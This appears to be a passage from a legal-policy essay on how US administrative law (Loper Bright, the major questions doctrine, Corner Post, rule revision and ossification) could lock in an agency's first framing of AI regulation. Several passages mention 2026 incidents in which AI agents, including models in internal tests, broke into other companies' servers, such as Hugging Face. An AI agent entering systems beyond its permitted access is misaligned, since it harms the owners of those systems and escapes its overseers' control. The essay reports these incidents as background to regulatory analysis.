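President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 gave the FCC a different task, which is to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the commission must begin within 90 days after the Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws. Commerce missed its 11 March deadline, and Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that the list was still not public. FCC chairman Brendan Carr has promised to open a proceeding, but FedScoop reported that he told a questioner the commission was "open-minded on where that goes".

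On 29 November, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) listed the main federal attempts to override state AI laws: the executive order, a White House framework for legislation, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. The list includes no FCC ruling. The FTC (2026) argues in its statement that a state law is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Colorado replaced its 2024 law in May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it, so that dispute did not test the administration's theories either.

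The argument has largely moved to Congress. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from putting new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan called for a version that would let more protective state laws stand. Either approach would give courts a recent statute to interpret instead of one about telephone service.

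A statute can also lock in a framing. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December at which Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a provision in the bill that would hold off state laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. Technology trade association leader Matt Schruers worried that states would define AI products differently and leave companies unsure which rules applied. A national definition would solve that problem, but Congress would have to amend it if it turned out to be wrong.

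### The discretion that agencies keep

Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still leave some decisions to an agency by telling it to define a term or to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable". A court then decides where the agency's discretion ends and whether the agency reasoned properly, but the agency chooses the policy within those limits.

The Fifth Circuit applied this in *Mayfield v. Department of Labor* in September 2024. Federal law exempts managers and professionals from overtime pay and lets the Labor Department "define and delimit" the exemption. The department had used a minimum salary as part of its definition since 1938. The court upheld the minimum under the delegation and added that the department's long practice would also have earned respect under *Skidmore*.

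For AI, this discretion will often give agencies more room to change how a rule measures harm than to change what the rule covers. The FDA must find a "reasonable assurance" that certain medical devices are safe and effective. If hospitals learn that diagnostic software gets worse after updates, the agency has considerable room to ask for different evidence. But a court would decide whether a general chatbot that answers health questions is a "device" without deferring to the FDA, because that question is about the statute's meaning.

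### Old rules and new challengers

Courts can now reject an old agency reading of a statute as readily as a new one, which weakens lock-in. *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*, decided three days after *Loper Bright*, gives challengers more time to sue. Corner Post, a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018, challenged a 2011 Federal Reserve rule that capped the fees merchants pay on debit card purchases, arguing that the cap was too high. The government replied that the six-year limit for such lawsuits had run out before the truck stop existed. The Supreme Court held that the six years begin when a rule first injures the person suing.

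The D.C. Circuit upheld the fee rule in 2014, relying partly on Chevron deference. In August 2025 a federal judge in North Dakota, reading the statute independently, decided that the Federal Reserve had counted costs that Congress meant to exclude. He struck the rule down but put his order on hold during an appeal. His decision rejected part of the cost measure that the agency had chosen 14 years earlier.

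A company founded in 2034 could use *Corner Post* in the same way against an AI rule from 2027. This would help remove outdated framings, but it would not help an agency replace them, because a judge who strikes down a rule about chatbots does not write a new one about agents. The decision also does more for companies burdened by a rule than for people the rule fails to protect, since a person hurt by an AI agent gains little when a court strikes down a rule that never covered agents.

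Some statutes set their own deadlines for challenges. Challengers generally have to ask an appeals court to review an FCC order within 60 days of the order. But in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of a 1991 law on unwanted calls and faxes when private parties sue each other under it. In 2024 the FCC had ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under that law. That reading seems natural, but a judge who disagreed would no longer have to accept it.

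### Predictions from 2024 and results since

At the January 2024 oral argument on *Chevron*, Justice Kagan raised the example of a future AI statute. She said Congress could hardly foresee what such a statute would need to cover and would want an agency, not a court, to fill the gaps. At the end of 2024, the Congressional Research Service thought it was still unclear whether agencies would lose more cases without *Chevron*. Evidence from the lower courts suggested that they might, but judges could give more weight to agency views under *Skidmore* or find more often that Congress had delegated a decision to the agency.

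The FCC lost its broadband case, which was a dispute about a definition. The Labor Department won its overtime case because Congress had delegated to it the power to define the exemption. An agency writing an AI rule would therefore want to rely on a similar delegation if it has one.

Agencies may also change how they read statutes before anyone sues. The Congressional Research Service suggested that they might interpret statutes more as judges do and avoid expansive readings. An agency unsure whether its statute covers AI agents could therefore leave them out of its first proposal without any court having ruled on the question.

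## The major questions doctrine and the incentive to describe AI rules narrowly

An agency may leave AI agents out of a proposal as a legal strategy. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a matter of vast economic or political significance, and statutes written before the technology existed rarely provide it. An agency can improve its chances in court by making its rule look small and familiar, and this affects how it describes the technology and the harm.

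### From cigarettes to student loans

In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes, reasoning that nicotine is a drug and a cigarette is a device for delivering it. The agency had said for decades that it had no such power. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), partly because it doubted that Congress would have left a decision of such "economic and political significance" to an agency without saying so clearly. Congress gave the FDA the authority by statute in 2009.

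*More Major Questions Hypocrisy* (Leske, 2026) traces the idea back further, to a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical that causes cancer at high exposures. The Labor Department had set the strictest workplace limit that industry could feasibly meet, without first finding that lower exposures posed a significant risk. A plurality of the Court required that finding. It would not assume, without a clear mandate from Congress, that the department had "unprecedented power over American industry".

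The doctrine has a weak version and a strong one. Under the weak version, a court that finds a question major stops deferring to the agency and reads the statute for itself. The Court did this in *King v. Burwell* (2015), a case about tax credits for health insurance, and still agreed with the agency. Under the strong version, the agency loses unless it can point to a clear statement from Congress. Since *Loper Bright*, courts no longer defer to agencies on the meaning of statutes, so the weak version now makes little difference.

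The Court adopted the strong version of the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act tells EPA to base certain limits on the "best system of emission reduction", and EPA had read "system" to include moving electricity generation from coal plants to gas, wind and solar. The Court accepted that the word could have this meaning but held that a possible meaning was not enough for a rule of such importance. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), it applied similar reasoning to the Education Department's plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt under a power to "waive or modify" loan rules in emergencies.

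The Court has never said exactly what makes a question major. Hemel (2025), in *Major Questions Avoidance and Anti-Avoidance*, collects most of the signs it has used:

- **Scale.** The Court has counted people, money, regions and industries. A 2021 workplace rule on COVID-19 vaccination and testing covered 84 million workers.
- **Novelty.** Judges are suspicious when an agency finds a new power in an old statute.
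- **Expertise.** The agency that issued the vaccine rule, OSHA, regulates workplace hazards, and the Court thought a general public health measure was outside its field.
- **Political controversy.** In a 2006 case on assisted suicide, the Court noted the "earnest and profound debate across the country".

### The tariff case

In the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Justices held that a 1977 statute on economic emergencies does not let the president impose tariffs. President Trump had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the statute. Chief Justice Roberts found it significant that no president had used the statute for tariffs in half a century. He also cited the government's own projection that the tariffs would reduce the national deficit by $4 trillion, far more than the amount at stake in the student loan case.

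Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of his opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson agreed with the result but thought ordinary interpretation was enough to reach it. Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented.

The doctrine has more support than the three votes may suggest, because all three dissenters had joined the majorities in *West Virginia* and *Nebraska*. But its supporters disagree about what it is. According to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Supreme Court Invalidates Executive Tariffs Under IEEPA*, Gorsuch treats it as a clear-statement rule that protects Congress's constitutional role, while Barrett treats it as part of reading a text in context. The law firm Venable (2026) describes the same split, between a special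 rule and one interpretive tool among others. An agency regulating AI under an old statute would prefer Barrett's approach, because she has written that context can make up for a lack of explicit text if it makes the agency's reading convincing.

The Justices also disagree about exceptions to the doctrine. Kavanaugh would exempt foreign affairs. Roberts rejected that exception for tariffs but was careful to leave open an exception for other powers that affect foreign relations. Legal Theory Blog's *Eichensehr on the Major Questions Doctrine, Exceptions, and Foreign Affairs* (2026) presents an essay by the Harvard law professor Kristen Eichensehr, who concludes that the case doesn't settle whether or how the Court will apply the doctrine to foreign affairs.

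This gives the government a reason to describe AI as a foreign threat. That description fits a hostile state stealing a model, but it fits the 2026 break-ins poorly, because the models came from American companies and acted without any foreign government's involvement.

### How the incentive works

For domestic AI rules, the incentive to describe the problem narrowly arises in four steps:

1. A new risk appears, and the agency's only statute is decades old.
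2. If the rule looks major, a court will probably demand clear authorization that the statute does not contain.
3. The agency controls some of the signs. It can cover fewer companies, and it can describe the risk as a new example of something it has regulated for years.
4. It has to make these choices before it publishes its proposal, because afterward the logical outgrowth test makes the rule hard to widen.

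The Court has sometimes encouraged this openly. When it blocked OSHA's vaccine rule, it added that the agency could still regulate workplaces where the virus posed a special danger, such as laboratories that study it.

These steps explain why a first framing might be narrow, but lock-in also requires that the framing last. It can last because courts are suspicious when an agency claims a power it has not claimed before. Suppose an agency treats break-ins by AI agents as a product defect for ten years, then decides that the problem is broader and that its statute covers more. Companies will argue, as the tobacco industry did, that the agency never claimed this power before. Statements by officials can have the same effect. The chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said in 2021 that "only Congress could really address" cryptocurrency exchanges. When the SEC later sued such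 companies under statutes from the 1930s, critics used his words against it.

A narrow first rule can also help an agency expand later by giving it a precedent to cite. Hemel adds that an agency that regulates one industry at a time can use what it learns from the first to write better rules for the others. This could be an advantage in regulating AI, since it would delay the broad choices until officials know more.

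Courts may, however, consider how far an agency's reading of a statute could later extend. In 2014 EPA wanted to require permits for greenhouse gases only from facilities that emit at least 100,000 tons a year. The Supreme Court rejected EPA's reading of the statute, observing that it would also cover the millions of facilities that emitted 100 to 250 tons. Hemel considers this case unusual because EPA itself had acknowledged how far its interpretation reached. Other agencies are unlikely to make an acknowledgment that would help their opponents.

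### Documented and inferred avoidance

Hemel calls the general behavior "major questions avoidance" and describes four tactics. An agency can slice one large rule into several small ones. It can combine rules under different statutes to reach the same goal, which he calls "lumping." It can also gloss over a rule's importance with technical language, or bypass rulemaking by issuing guidance or bringing enforcement cases.

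He documents avoidance clearly in one case, student debt. After the Court blocked the Education Department's first plan, the department turned to other statutes. Within eleven months, the administration announced it had canceled $167 billion for 4.75 million borrowers through smaller measures. President Biden said publicly that the Court had blocked the plan but "that didn't stop us". Courts later blocked some of the new measures.

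The other cases rest on inference, as Hemel mostly acknowledges. In 2024 EPA issued separate rules on coal plants' carbon emissions, toxic air pollutants and wastewater, which together put heavy pressure on coal. He says nobody can know whether EPA would have chosen one broad rule if it had won in 2022. In his possible example of glossing, the director of the Centers for Disease Control called a ban on evictions "tailored" in a radio interview, although it covered about 90% of the population.

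None of his main examples concerns AI, and the evidence is thinnest that agencies describe new risks in old terms, which is the behavior that matters most here. The legal scholar Blake Emerson predicted in 2018 that the doctrine would push agencies to present choices about values as technical ones. Two other scholars, Jody Freeman and Matthew Stephenson, agree that government lawyers may recommend this, but point out that political appointees usually want credit for doing something big. Biden's speeches about student debt support their point.

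Avoiding the doctrine through small rules also takes a lot of work, because each rule has to go through the full procedure. EPA could perhaps manage this, since it issued 384 rules in 2023. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, an obvious candidate to regulate hiring software, issued three that year. One corrected a typographical error and another updated figures for inflation.

Describing an AI rule narrowly also carries legal risk. An agency that describes break-ins by AI agents as routine product defects, and never discusses the companies whose servers the agents enter, could lose under *State Farm* for ignoring an important aspect of the problem. If the agency splits a rule into narrower ones, challengers can also argue that it treats similar industries differently without a good reason.

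Hemel doubts that courts could do much to stop agencies from avoiding the major questions doctrine through a series of small rules. A court that judges the first rule by those that might follow has to imagine rules that do not exist. If it waits for the last one, companies may have complied with the first for years, and only an unusually determined court would unwind the whole series.

### Incident reports and licenses

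Writing one duty in two ways shows the effect on an AI rule. Suppose the invented chatbot agency works under a 1972 consumer safety statute. The statute lets it collect reports of dangerous defects and set "reasonable" safety requirements for products, but it does not mention software or licenses. After the incidents of 2026, the agency wants developers to account for whether their AI agents break into other people's systems.

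In the first version, a developer must report each known break-in within 15 days. In the second, the developer must give the agency evidence that an agent will not break in, and must obtain a license before releasing it.

| Sign of a major question | Incident reports | License before release |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Low if only developers report, higher if every business using agents must | High, because the agency could hold back an industry's products |
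| Political controversy | Some, mostly about trade secrets and publicity | High, because licensing AI models is a national dispute |
| New power in an old statute | Low, because the agency already collects defect reports | High, because the statute has never required a license |
| Outside usual expertise | Moderate, because staff know injuries better than computer intrusions | High, because staff must predict how a general-purpose system will behave |

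The reporting rule has a fair chance of surviving review. The license would almost certainly fail under the strong version of the doctrine. Under the weak version, the agency could argue that a license is a reasonable safety requirement, but a judge reading the statute independently might well disagree.

A cautious agency would therefore require reports, as the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 for the most capable models. The object and the responsible party would stay the same, but the agency would measure harm after it happened instead of testing for it beforehand. The agency would have changed the framing without any new evidence about which approach works better.

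If the agency argues that all software is a "product", its opponents can say that its reading covers almost the whole economy. Limiting the rule to agents that companies sell to consumers would be safer, but it would leave out agents in internal tests, which caused many of the 2026 incidents. The agency could also present break-ins as data breaches, a familiar problem, and measure harm by the number of personal records stolen. If OpenAI's models took no personal records from Hugging Face, the agency would then count the harm of that break-in as zero.

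Licensing is controversial enough that the federal government avoided the label even as it extended its influence over new models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a process for testing the most capable ones. The National Security Agency would lead a classified process to decide which models qualify. The legal publication Lawfare reports that the order's drafters expected critics to call it a back-door licensing scheme, so they added a sentence disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

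Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organization, argues that this and other steps amount to a licensing regime in practice. By October the administration had not released its framework, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

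This looks a lot like glossing or bypassing, but fear of the major questions doctrine is only one possible explanation. The administration also had political reasons to call the process voluntary, since it had spent much of the previous year attacking regulations that might hold AI back.

A formal licensing rule might face other legal obstacles. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

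### Whether enforcement offers a way out

An agency might try to avoid the doctrine by suing one company instead of writing a rule for the whole industry. The FTC, for example, could claim that releasing an AI agent that breaks into servers is an unfair practice. The scholars Todd Phillips and Beau Baumann argue that the doctrine should not apply to such cases, because a court supervises each one from the beginning and a single case does not regulate an entire industry.

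Capozzi (2026), the solicitor general of Missouri and a prominent defender of the doctrine, disagrees in *Agency Enforcement Proceedings and the Major Questions Doctrine*. He argues that an agency can change the law for a whole industry by suing a few companies, so a court should examine the full power the agency claims and not only the case in front of it. He cites an 1897 decision in which the Supreme Court refused to enforce a federal commission's railroad rates because Congress had not clearly given the commission power to set them, and a 1958 decision that the State Department could not deny passports to suspected Communists.

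Those decisions predate the modern doctrine, so they support him only by analogy. His better evidence is a 2023 case in which the Fifth Circuit relied partly on the doctrine to reject a labor board ruling against Tesla, which had stopped employees from wearing union T-shirts in place of uniforms. But in 2024 a federal judge in New York rejected an attempt by Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, to use the doctrine against the SEC. She thought the crypto industry was not important enough to compare with the industries in the Supreme Court's cases. AI companies would find it easier to show that their industry is important enough.

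If Capozzi is right, enforcement does little to relieve the pressure on agencies to describe AI narrowly. If Phillips and Baumann are right, agencies will probably bring more cases and write fewer rules, as both scholars accept. That could produce a different sort of early framing, because policy made through lawsuits, Capozzi warns, can depend too much on the peculiar facts of one case. The law on AI agents might then develop around what the first defendant did.

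### When the incentive is weak

Large rules can survive the major questions doctrine. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court allowed the health department to require COVID-19 vaccination for staff at hospitals and other facilities that take federal health funding. The dissenters thought this was a major question, but the majority did not treat it as one. The department had long set health and safety conditions for those facilities, including rules on infection control.

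The FDA could make a similar argument for a far-reaching rule on diagnostic software, but no agency could easily make it for general-purpose AI, which is not any agency's traditional subject. So even when the doctrine permits a large rule, it favors one that treats AI as a medical device or a lending tool. The agencies' statutes already divide the subject in much the same way, so it is hard to say how much the doctrine adds.

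The doctrine can also stop a rule completely. If a court strikes down the license requirement and the agency gives up, no framing is locked in, because there is no rule. The public may be better or worse off, but any harm comes from the lack of regulation. This is mostly what happened to the FDA with tobacco, since for nine years it had no rule to revise.

Leske thinks the doctrine has no sound basis. He argues that neither the founding debates nor the practice of the first Congress supports the claim, made by the Justices who use it, that it protects Congress's power to legislate and follows the Constitution's original meaning. He also argues that it moves decisions from agencies to judges, even where Congress chose broad words on purpose. Capozzi sees broad words as a danger because they let agencies use vague, old statutes to settle modern disputes that voters' current representatives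 should decide. He also says the doctrine makes policy steadier, and cites the reversals over net neutrality as an example of what happens without it.

Capozzi has a good point about reversals that follow elections. His argument is weaker when an agency wants to change course because it has learned something, since courts applying the doctrine are suspicious of new powers found in old statutes whatever the agency's reason.

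Congress can remove the difficulty by clearly authorizing AI rules. The tariff statutes that Roberts contrasted with the 1977 law give this kind of clear authority. They mention duties by name, limit their size or duration, and often require an investigation first. A statute on AI could likewise name licenses and specify which systems need them.

But the more precisely Congress names a system, the sooner the statute may go out of date. If Congress had clearly authorized licenses for chatbots in 2023, an agency that tried to use that power for AI agents in 2026 could have faced the same objection. Congress could avoid this by authorizing licenses for any AI system that poses a serious danger and letting the agency define those systems, as it lets the Labor Department define who is exempt from overtime pay. The licensing authority would then be explicit, and the agency could update the definition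 as the evidence changed.

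## Changing a rule after it is final

An agency with authority to update a definition still has to amend its rule to do so. The APA defines rulemaking as "formulating, amending, or repealing a rule", so an agency normally has to go through notice and comment again to change or drop a final rule. Wagner, West and colleagues (2016) describe this as well settled in a working draft of *Dynamic Rulemaking*. The main exception, for good cause, covers changes too minor to interest the public.

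Agencies can't reliably avoid notice and comment by postponing a rule instead of repealing it. In 2004 the Second Circuit held that the Energy Department needed notice and comment to suspend a rule's effective date indefinitely. Wagner and colleagues note, however, that courts have been more tolerant of short delays.

If the invented chatbot agency learned in 2028 that its six-subject test for false answers no longer measured anything useful, it could not end the test just by announcing it. It could perhaps stop enforcing the rule, but the text would remain in force, and many companies would keep testing in case a later administration enforced it again.

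### The day a rule becomes final

Officials can withdraw a rule without public comment for a short time after they finish it. The D.C. Circuit explained when that period ends in *National Council of Agricultural Employers v. DOL* (2025).

In 2019 the Labor Department proposed changes to its rules on H-2A visas, which let farms hire foreign workers temporarily. It received more than 83,000 comments. On 11 January 2021, nine days before President Biden took office, the department sent what it called a final rule to the Office of the Federal Register and asked for emergency publication. The office replied that it had a "relentless backlog" and could not publish the rule by 19 January. The department then posted the rule on its own website with a press release. The new administration withdrew it on 20 January, and in 2022 the department issued a different final rule based on the same 2019 proposal.

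A farm employers' group argued that the 2021 rule was already final, so the department should have taken comments again before replacing it. The court disagreed. A rule ordinarily becomes final when the Office of the Federal Register makes it available for public inspection, usually one business day before publication. The 2021 rule was never made available for inspection, and every page of the online version carried a warning that only the published text would be official. The same court had held in 2022 that an agency needs notice and comment to withdraw a rule once it is on public inspection, even if it has not appeared in the Federal Register.

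So a single day can decide whether a change takes a phone call or many months. If OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in while a chatbot rule was waiting at the Office of the Federal Register, the agency could have withdrawn the rule and rewritten it, but the logical outgrowth test would still have kept it from adding AI agents. In the visa case, nobody disputed that both rules passed that test, and the department changed its choice because of an election, not new evidence. Withdrawing a rule at the last minute lets an agency choose again among the options it has already raised, but not adopt a new framing.

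### The reasons an agency must give

An agency also has to justify the change. The leading case is *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), about swearing on television. The FCC had generally tolerated an isolated swear word in a live broadcast, then decided that even one could be indecent. The Supreme Court refused to review a policy more strictly just because it replaced an older one. As quoted in Ballotpedia's *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc*, the Court wrote that the statute must permit the new policy, and the agency must have good reasons for it and believe that it is better than the old one. The agency does not have to prove that it is better. It must normally also show that it knows it is changing course.

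The Court said an agency may have to explain more when its new findings of fact contradict its earlier ones or when people have relied heavily on the old policy.

An agency that changes a framing because it has learned something will often contradict its earlier findings, so it may owe a fuller explanation than an agency that reads the same facts differently after an election. The difference probably matters little in practice, though it seems backwards, because an agency that has learned something can cite the new evidence.

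Reliance was a greater obstacle in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The department had ended DACA, a program that protected from deportation about 700,000 immigrants who had come to the country as children. The Supreme Court struck down that decision, partly because the department had not considered how people had relied on the program when they enrolled in degree courses, started careers and bought homes. The Court also faulted the department for not considering whether to keep the protection from deportation and end only the benefits attached to it. The department could have concluded that other interests outweighed the reliance, but it had to weigh them first.

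The U.S. Supreme Court applied this doctrine in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), in which e-cigarette makers complained that the FDA had changed its standards before rejecting their flavored products. A court first asks whether the agency changed an existing policy, and the Justices found that the FDA had mostly kept to its earlier guidance. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025), the Court was unanimous, and Justice Alito wrote that a belief about how an agency will probably use its enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance interest.

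In the lending example, banks that had hired statisticians and bought software to measure refusal rates would have a reliance interest, which the agency would have to discuss before switching to a rule about steering applicants toward expensive loans. Banks that had merely expected the agency to overlook steering would have no such interest. The more firms adapt to a first framing, the more the agency has to explain in writing when it leaves that framing. This is a form of practical lock-in, but *Regents* does not give those firms a veto over the change.

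### The ossification thesis

These demands on agencies are part of a long argument about ossification, a term that E. Donald Elliott, a former EPA lawyer, used at a conference in 1990. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examines the idea.

The law professor Thomas McGarity developed the thesis in a 1992 article. He argued that over the previous 15 years rulemaking had become "increasingly rigid and burdensome", with four bad results:

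1. agencies fail to regulate;
2. the rules they do issue come late;
3. they abandon proposals before finishing them;
4. they turn to less suitable ways of making policy.

McGarity mainly blamed the courts, but also Congress and the White House. *Demystifying Deossification* (Seidenfeld 1997) explains how judges could have this effect. An agency can't know which issues a court will consider important, so its staff analyze even those they think are peripheral. Some agencies may then prefer to decide individual cases or issue policy statements instead of making rules, which gives the public less chance to take part.

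The usual example is the federal car safety regulator, which shifted from writing safety standards toward recalling defective cars. The scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst counted six agency losses in twelve court cases about its rules but only one in a recall case. An AI agency that made the same move would be choosing a different framing, because a recall deals with harm only after a product has failed.

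### Volume and speed at one department

Yackee and Yackee tested McGarity's claims on the Interior Department, whose responsibilities include national parks, public land and endangered species. They collected 2,792 proposals from 1950 through 1990 and matched them with 2,718 final rules. They then compared the years through 1975 with the later years, when ossification had supposedly set in.

Apart from the first few years, when the department rarely used notice and comment, its average yearly output of both proposals and final rules rose by more than 50% between the two periods. Much of the growth came from the Fish and Wildlife Service, which had to carry out the Endangered Species Act of 1973. The Bureau of Indian Affairs, by contrast, issued 28% fewer proposals a year. Other results were:

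| | Through 1975 | From 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | Nearly 89% | Nearly 88% |
| Of those, finished within about 200 days | About 80% | About 40% |
| Of those, finished within a year | About 90% | About 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service proposal | 1,161 words | 3,206 words |
| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

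The department did become slower. Yackee and Yackee still consider the evidence for serious ossification mixed and fairly weak, because the department finished about 90% of the later rules within two years and only 17 rules in the whole sample took five years or more. They also think the public may have gained something from the delay. A typical final rule from 1959 said only that the agency had considered all relevant matters, without naming them.

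William Jordan examined 61 rules that the D.C. Circuit sent back to agencies between 1985 and 1995 and found only five cases in which the agency failed to recover its policy. Connor Raso studied five agencies from 1996 to 2006 and found that they issued, on average, only about one significant guidance document for every twelve binding rules, so they were probably not replacing many rules with guidance.

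The Interior study is weaker evidence about AI. Yackee and Yackee measured time from the published proposal, so they missed the years that agencies can spend drafting it. They acknowledge that they also could not count rules that officials never proposed because the officials expected to lose in court. Another law professor, Richard Pierce, replied that ossification is a problem only for the much smaller number of controversial, high-stakes rules. A rule on the most capable AI models would almost certainly be one of those, so the department's average rule provides little evidence of how it would fare.

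### How often agencies revise their rules

The lock-in argument depends more on whether agencies revisit their rules than on how fast they issue them. McGarity, Wagner, West and their colleagues examined this in *Dynamic Rulemaking*, published in 2017, 25 years after McGarity's original article. They traced the history of 183 rules in four programs: EPA's limits on toxic air pollutants, its requirements for testing chemicals, OSHA's worker safety standards and the FCC's broadcast rules.

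The agencies had revised 73% of these rules at least once and published 462 revisions in all. EPA had revised nearly 90% of its rules in the sample, while OSHA and the FCC had each revised a little more than half. These figures probably understate how often the agencies revised their rules, since many of the OSHA and FCC rules that the researchers treated as originals were revisions of older ones.

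Some revisions corrected misprints, but others had more effect than their labels suggested. OSHA once changed "should" to "shall" in a construction rule and called it a technical correction, although the new word turned advice into a legal duty. One OSHA rule accumulated 189 changes over 361 published pages.

Only a third of the revisions went through notice and comment. People could respond to another quarter in other ways, such as by petition or after publication. EPA revised one chemical testing rule five times in six years without taking comments. Each change looked minor, but together they seem to have been significant. Wagner and colleagues suspect that agencies should have taken comments on some of the revisions in their sample.

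Agencies often revised rules on their own initiative. OSHA, for example, changed its rules for concrete construction after a series of tragedies. In other cases, companies and interest groups asked for changes in letters or petitions. Courts played a part in four of six detailed case studies of OSHA and FCC rules. In their 2016 draft, Wagner and colleagues found no jump in OSHA's revisions during the two years after a change of administration.

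This is strong evidence that agencies revise rules after finishing them. It is weaker evidence that they change framings, because the researchers counted revisions without separating changes of detail from changes in what a rule covers. Many of EPA's revisions to its testing rules changed how a laboratory runs a test but kept the test's purpose. A new framing would rarely be minor enough to skip public comment, so it would normally have to take the slower route.

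Wagner and colleagues warn that revision can favor well-organized groups over the general public when it depends on complaints. A chatbot company that finds a required test unworkable has good reason to write to the agency, but someone harmed by an AI agent may never learn that a rule on chatbots exists or that it could be extended.

### The case for rules that last

Nielson (2018) argues in *Optimal Ossification* that delay in changing rules can help agencies by making their promises believable. A company that needs ten years to earn back an investment will hesitate if the next administration could remove the agency's incentive in four years. The agency then has to offer a larger incentive to get the same investment than it might need if everyone knew the rule would be slow to change.

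Nielson also thinks delay can make the public more willing to accept a rule, because it gives people time to understand the rule and organize for or against it.

The investment argument applies to AI rules that require expensive equipment. A developer would be more willing to build a sealed test facility, with its own network and monitoring staff, if it expected the rule to last. The argument gives little support to a rule that only forbids something, as Nielson accepts. He also accepts that a commitment can be too credible, because an agency may encourage an activity, discover that it isn't useful, and then struggle to stop encouraging it. An agency would have this problem if its rule had led every developer to build facilities for catching false answers, and break-ins turned out to be the greater danger.

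He concludes that the aim should be the right amount of delay rather than the least possible, though he admits there isn't enough data to say how much that is.

### Writing a rule that can change

An agency can also try to plan for change when it writes the rule, for example by including an expiry date that ends the rule on a certain day unless the agency renews it. Normally an agency can keep a rule by doing nothing and must do a lot of work to drop it. An expiry date reverses this, and is meant to reduce practical lock-in. The agency also doesn't need a separate repeal, because people could comment on the expiry date when the agency first proposed it.

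But a busy agency may renew the old text without rethinking it, since copying is the easiest way to meet the deadline. It may also miss the deadline and leave the public with no rule, which would suit any company that had opposed the old one. Companies may stop investing in compliance as the deadline approaches, for the reasons Nielson gives.

A scheduled review keeps the rule in force but commits staff to looking at it again. This can reduce practical lock-in, and cognitive lock-in too if the reviewers ask open questions. Since 1980 the Regulatory Flexibility Act has required agencies to review, every ten years, any rule that significantly affects a substantial number of small businesses or small local governments. Agencies must consider changes in technology, among other factors. Every president since Jimmy Carter has also ordered reviews.

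More than 99% of the revisions that Wagner and colleagues studied appear to have come from agencies' informal decisions rather than formal reviews. A rule that covered only a few large AI developers might not qualify for the ten-year review. Agencies also miss deadlines. Seidenfeld cites a government audit that found EPA had met only 15 of the 66 deadlines in a hazardous waste statute by April 1988.

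When an agency does review a rule, how much it can change depends on the questions it asks. Congress told EPA to review its technology standards for toxic air pollutants at least every eight years, and also to consider whether unacceptable health risks remained after plants had installed the technology. Wagner and colleagues attribute a minority of the air pollution revisions to these instructions. In a similar review of the chatbot rule, staff could ask whether companies can now achieve fewer false answers. That would probably lead to a new number and leave the definition of a chatbot unchanged. Asking what serious harm remains would at least give staff a reason to look at AI agents.

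**Definitions that an agency can update.** A rule might apply to "high-risk systems" and list them in an appendix that the agency expects to revise. This reduces legal lock-in because companies know from the start that the list may grow. It also reduces practical lock-in if the agency can revise the list faster than the rest of the rule. But a faster procedure is safe only for small changes. If the agency added AI agents to a list of chatbots, it would put duties on companies the rule hadn't covered, and a court would probably require an ordinary comment period. Borrowing a definition from an outside standards body doesn't solve this, because a federal rule can adopt only a particular edition of a standard, not later ones.

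EPA's chemical testing rules were easy to update. Nearly three-quarters of the revisions were technical amendments that EPA agreed on with manufacturers, usually by letter, and published in an annual notice. In one case, EPA reported approving a single six-hour exposure in a test on mice but did not say what the test had required before. Manufacturers got quick decisions, but the public often heard about the changes too late to object.

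**Advance commitments.** Wansley (2015), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device*, proposes that an agency plan a stricter version of a rule when it issues the first one. It would work like this:

1. The agency issues a rule and describes a stricter version that it would adopt if the benefits came to justify the costs.
2. Someone outside the agency, such as a company with a cheaper safety technology or a campaign group, presents credible evidence that this has happened.
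3. The agency must then redo its analysis, using the stricter version as its proposal and considering only new information about costs and benefits.
4. It will probably adopt the stricter version and describe the next one, but it can also keep the old rule, relax it or go further if the evidence supports that.

Wansley's main example is lead. In 1950 doctors had no interest in treating children whose blood lead was three times the level that would later prompt aggressive treatment. The first meaningful federal limits on lead paint came in 1971, and a legal ban on leaded gasoline took effect only in 1995. Wansley argues that an earlier commitment to stricter limits would have encouraged companies to develop substitutes, because a company with a substitute could have used it to force the next tightening of the limits and then sold it to everyone else.

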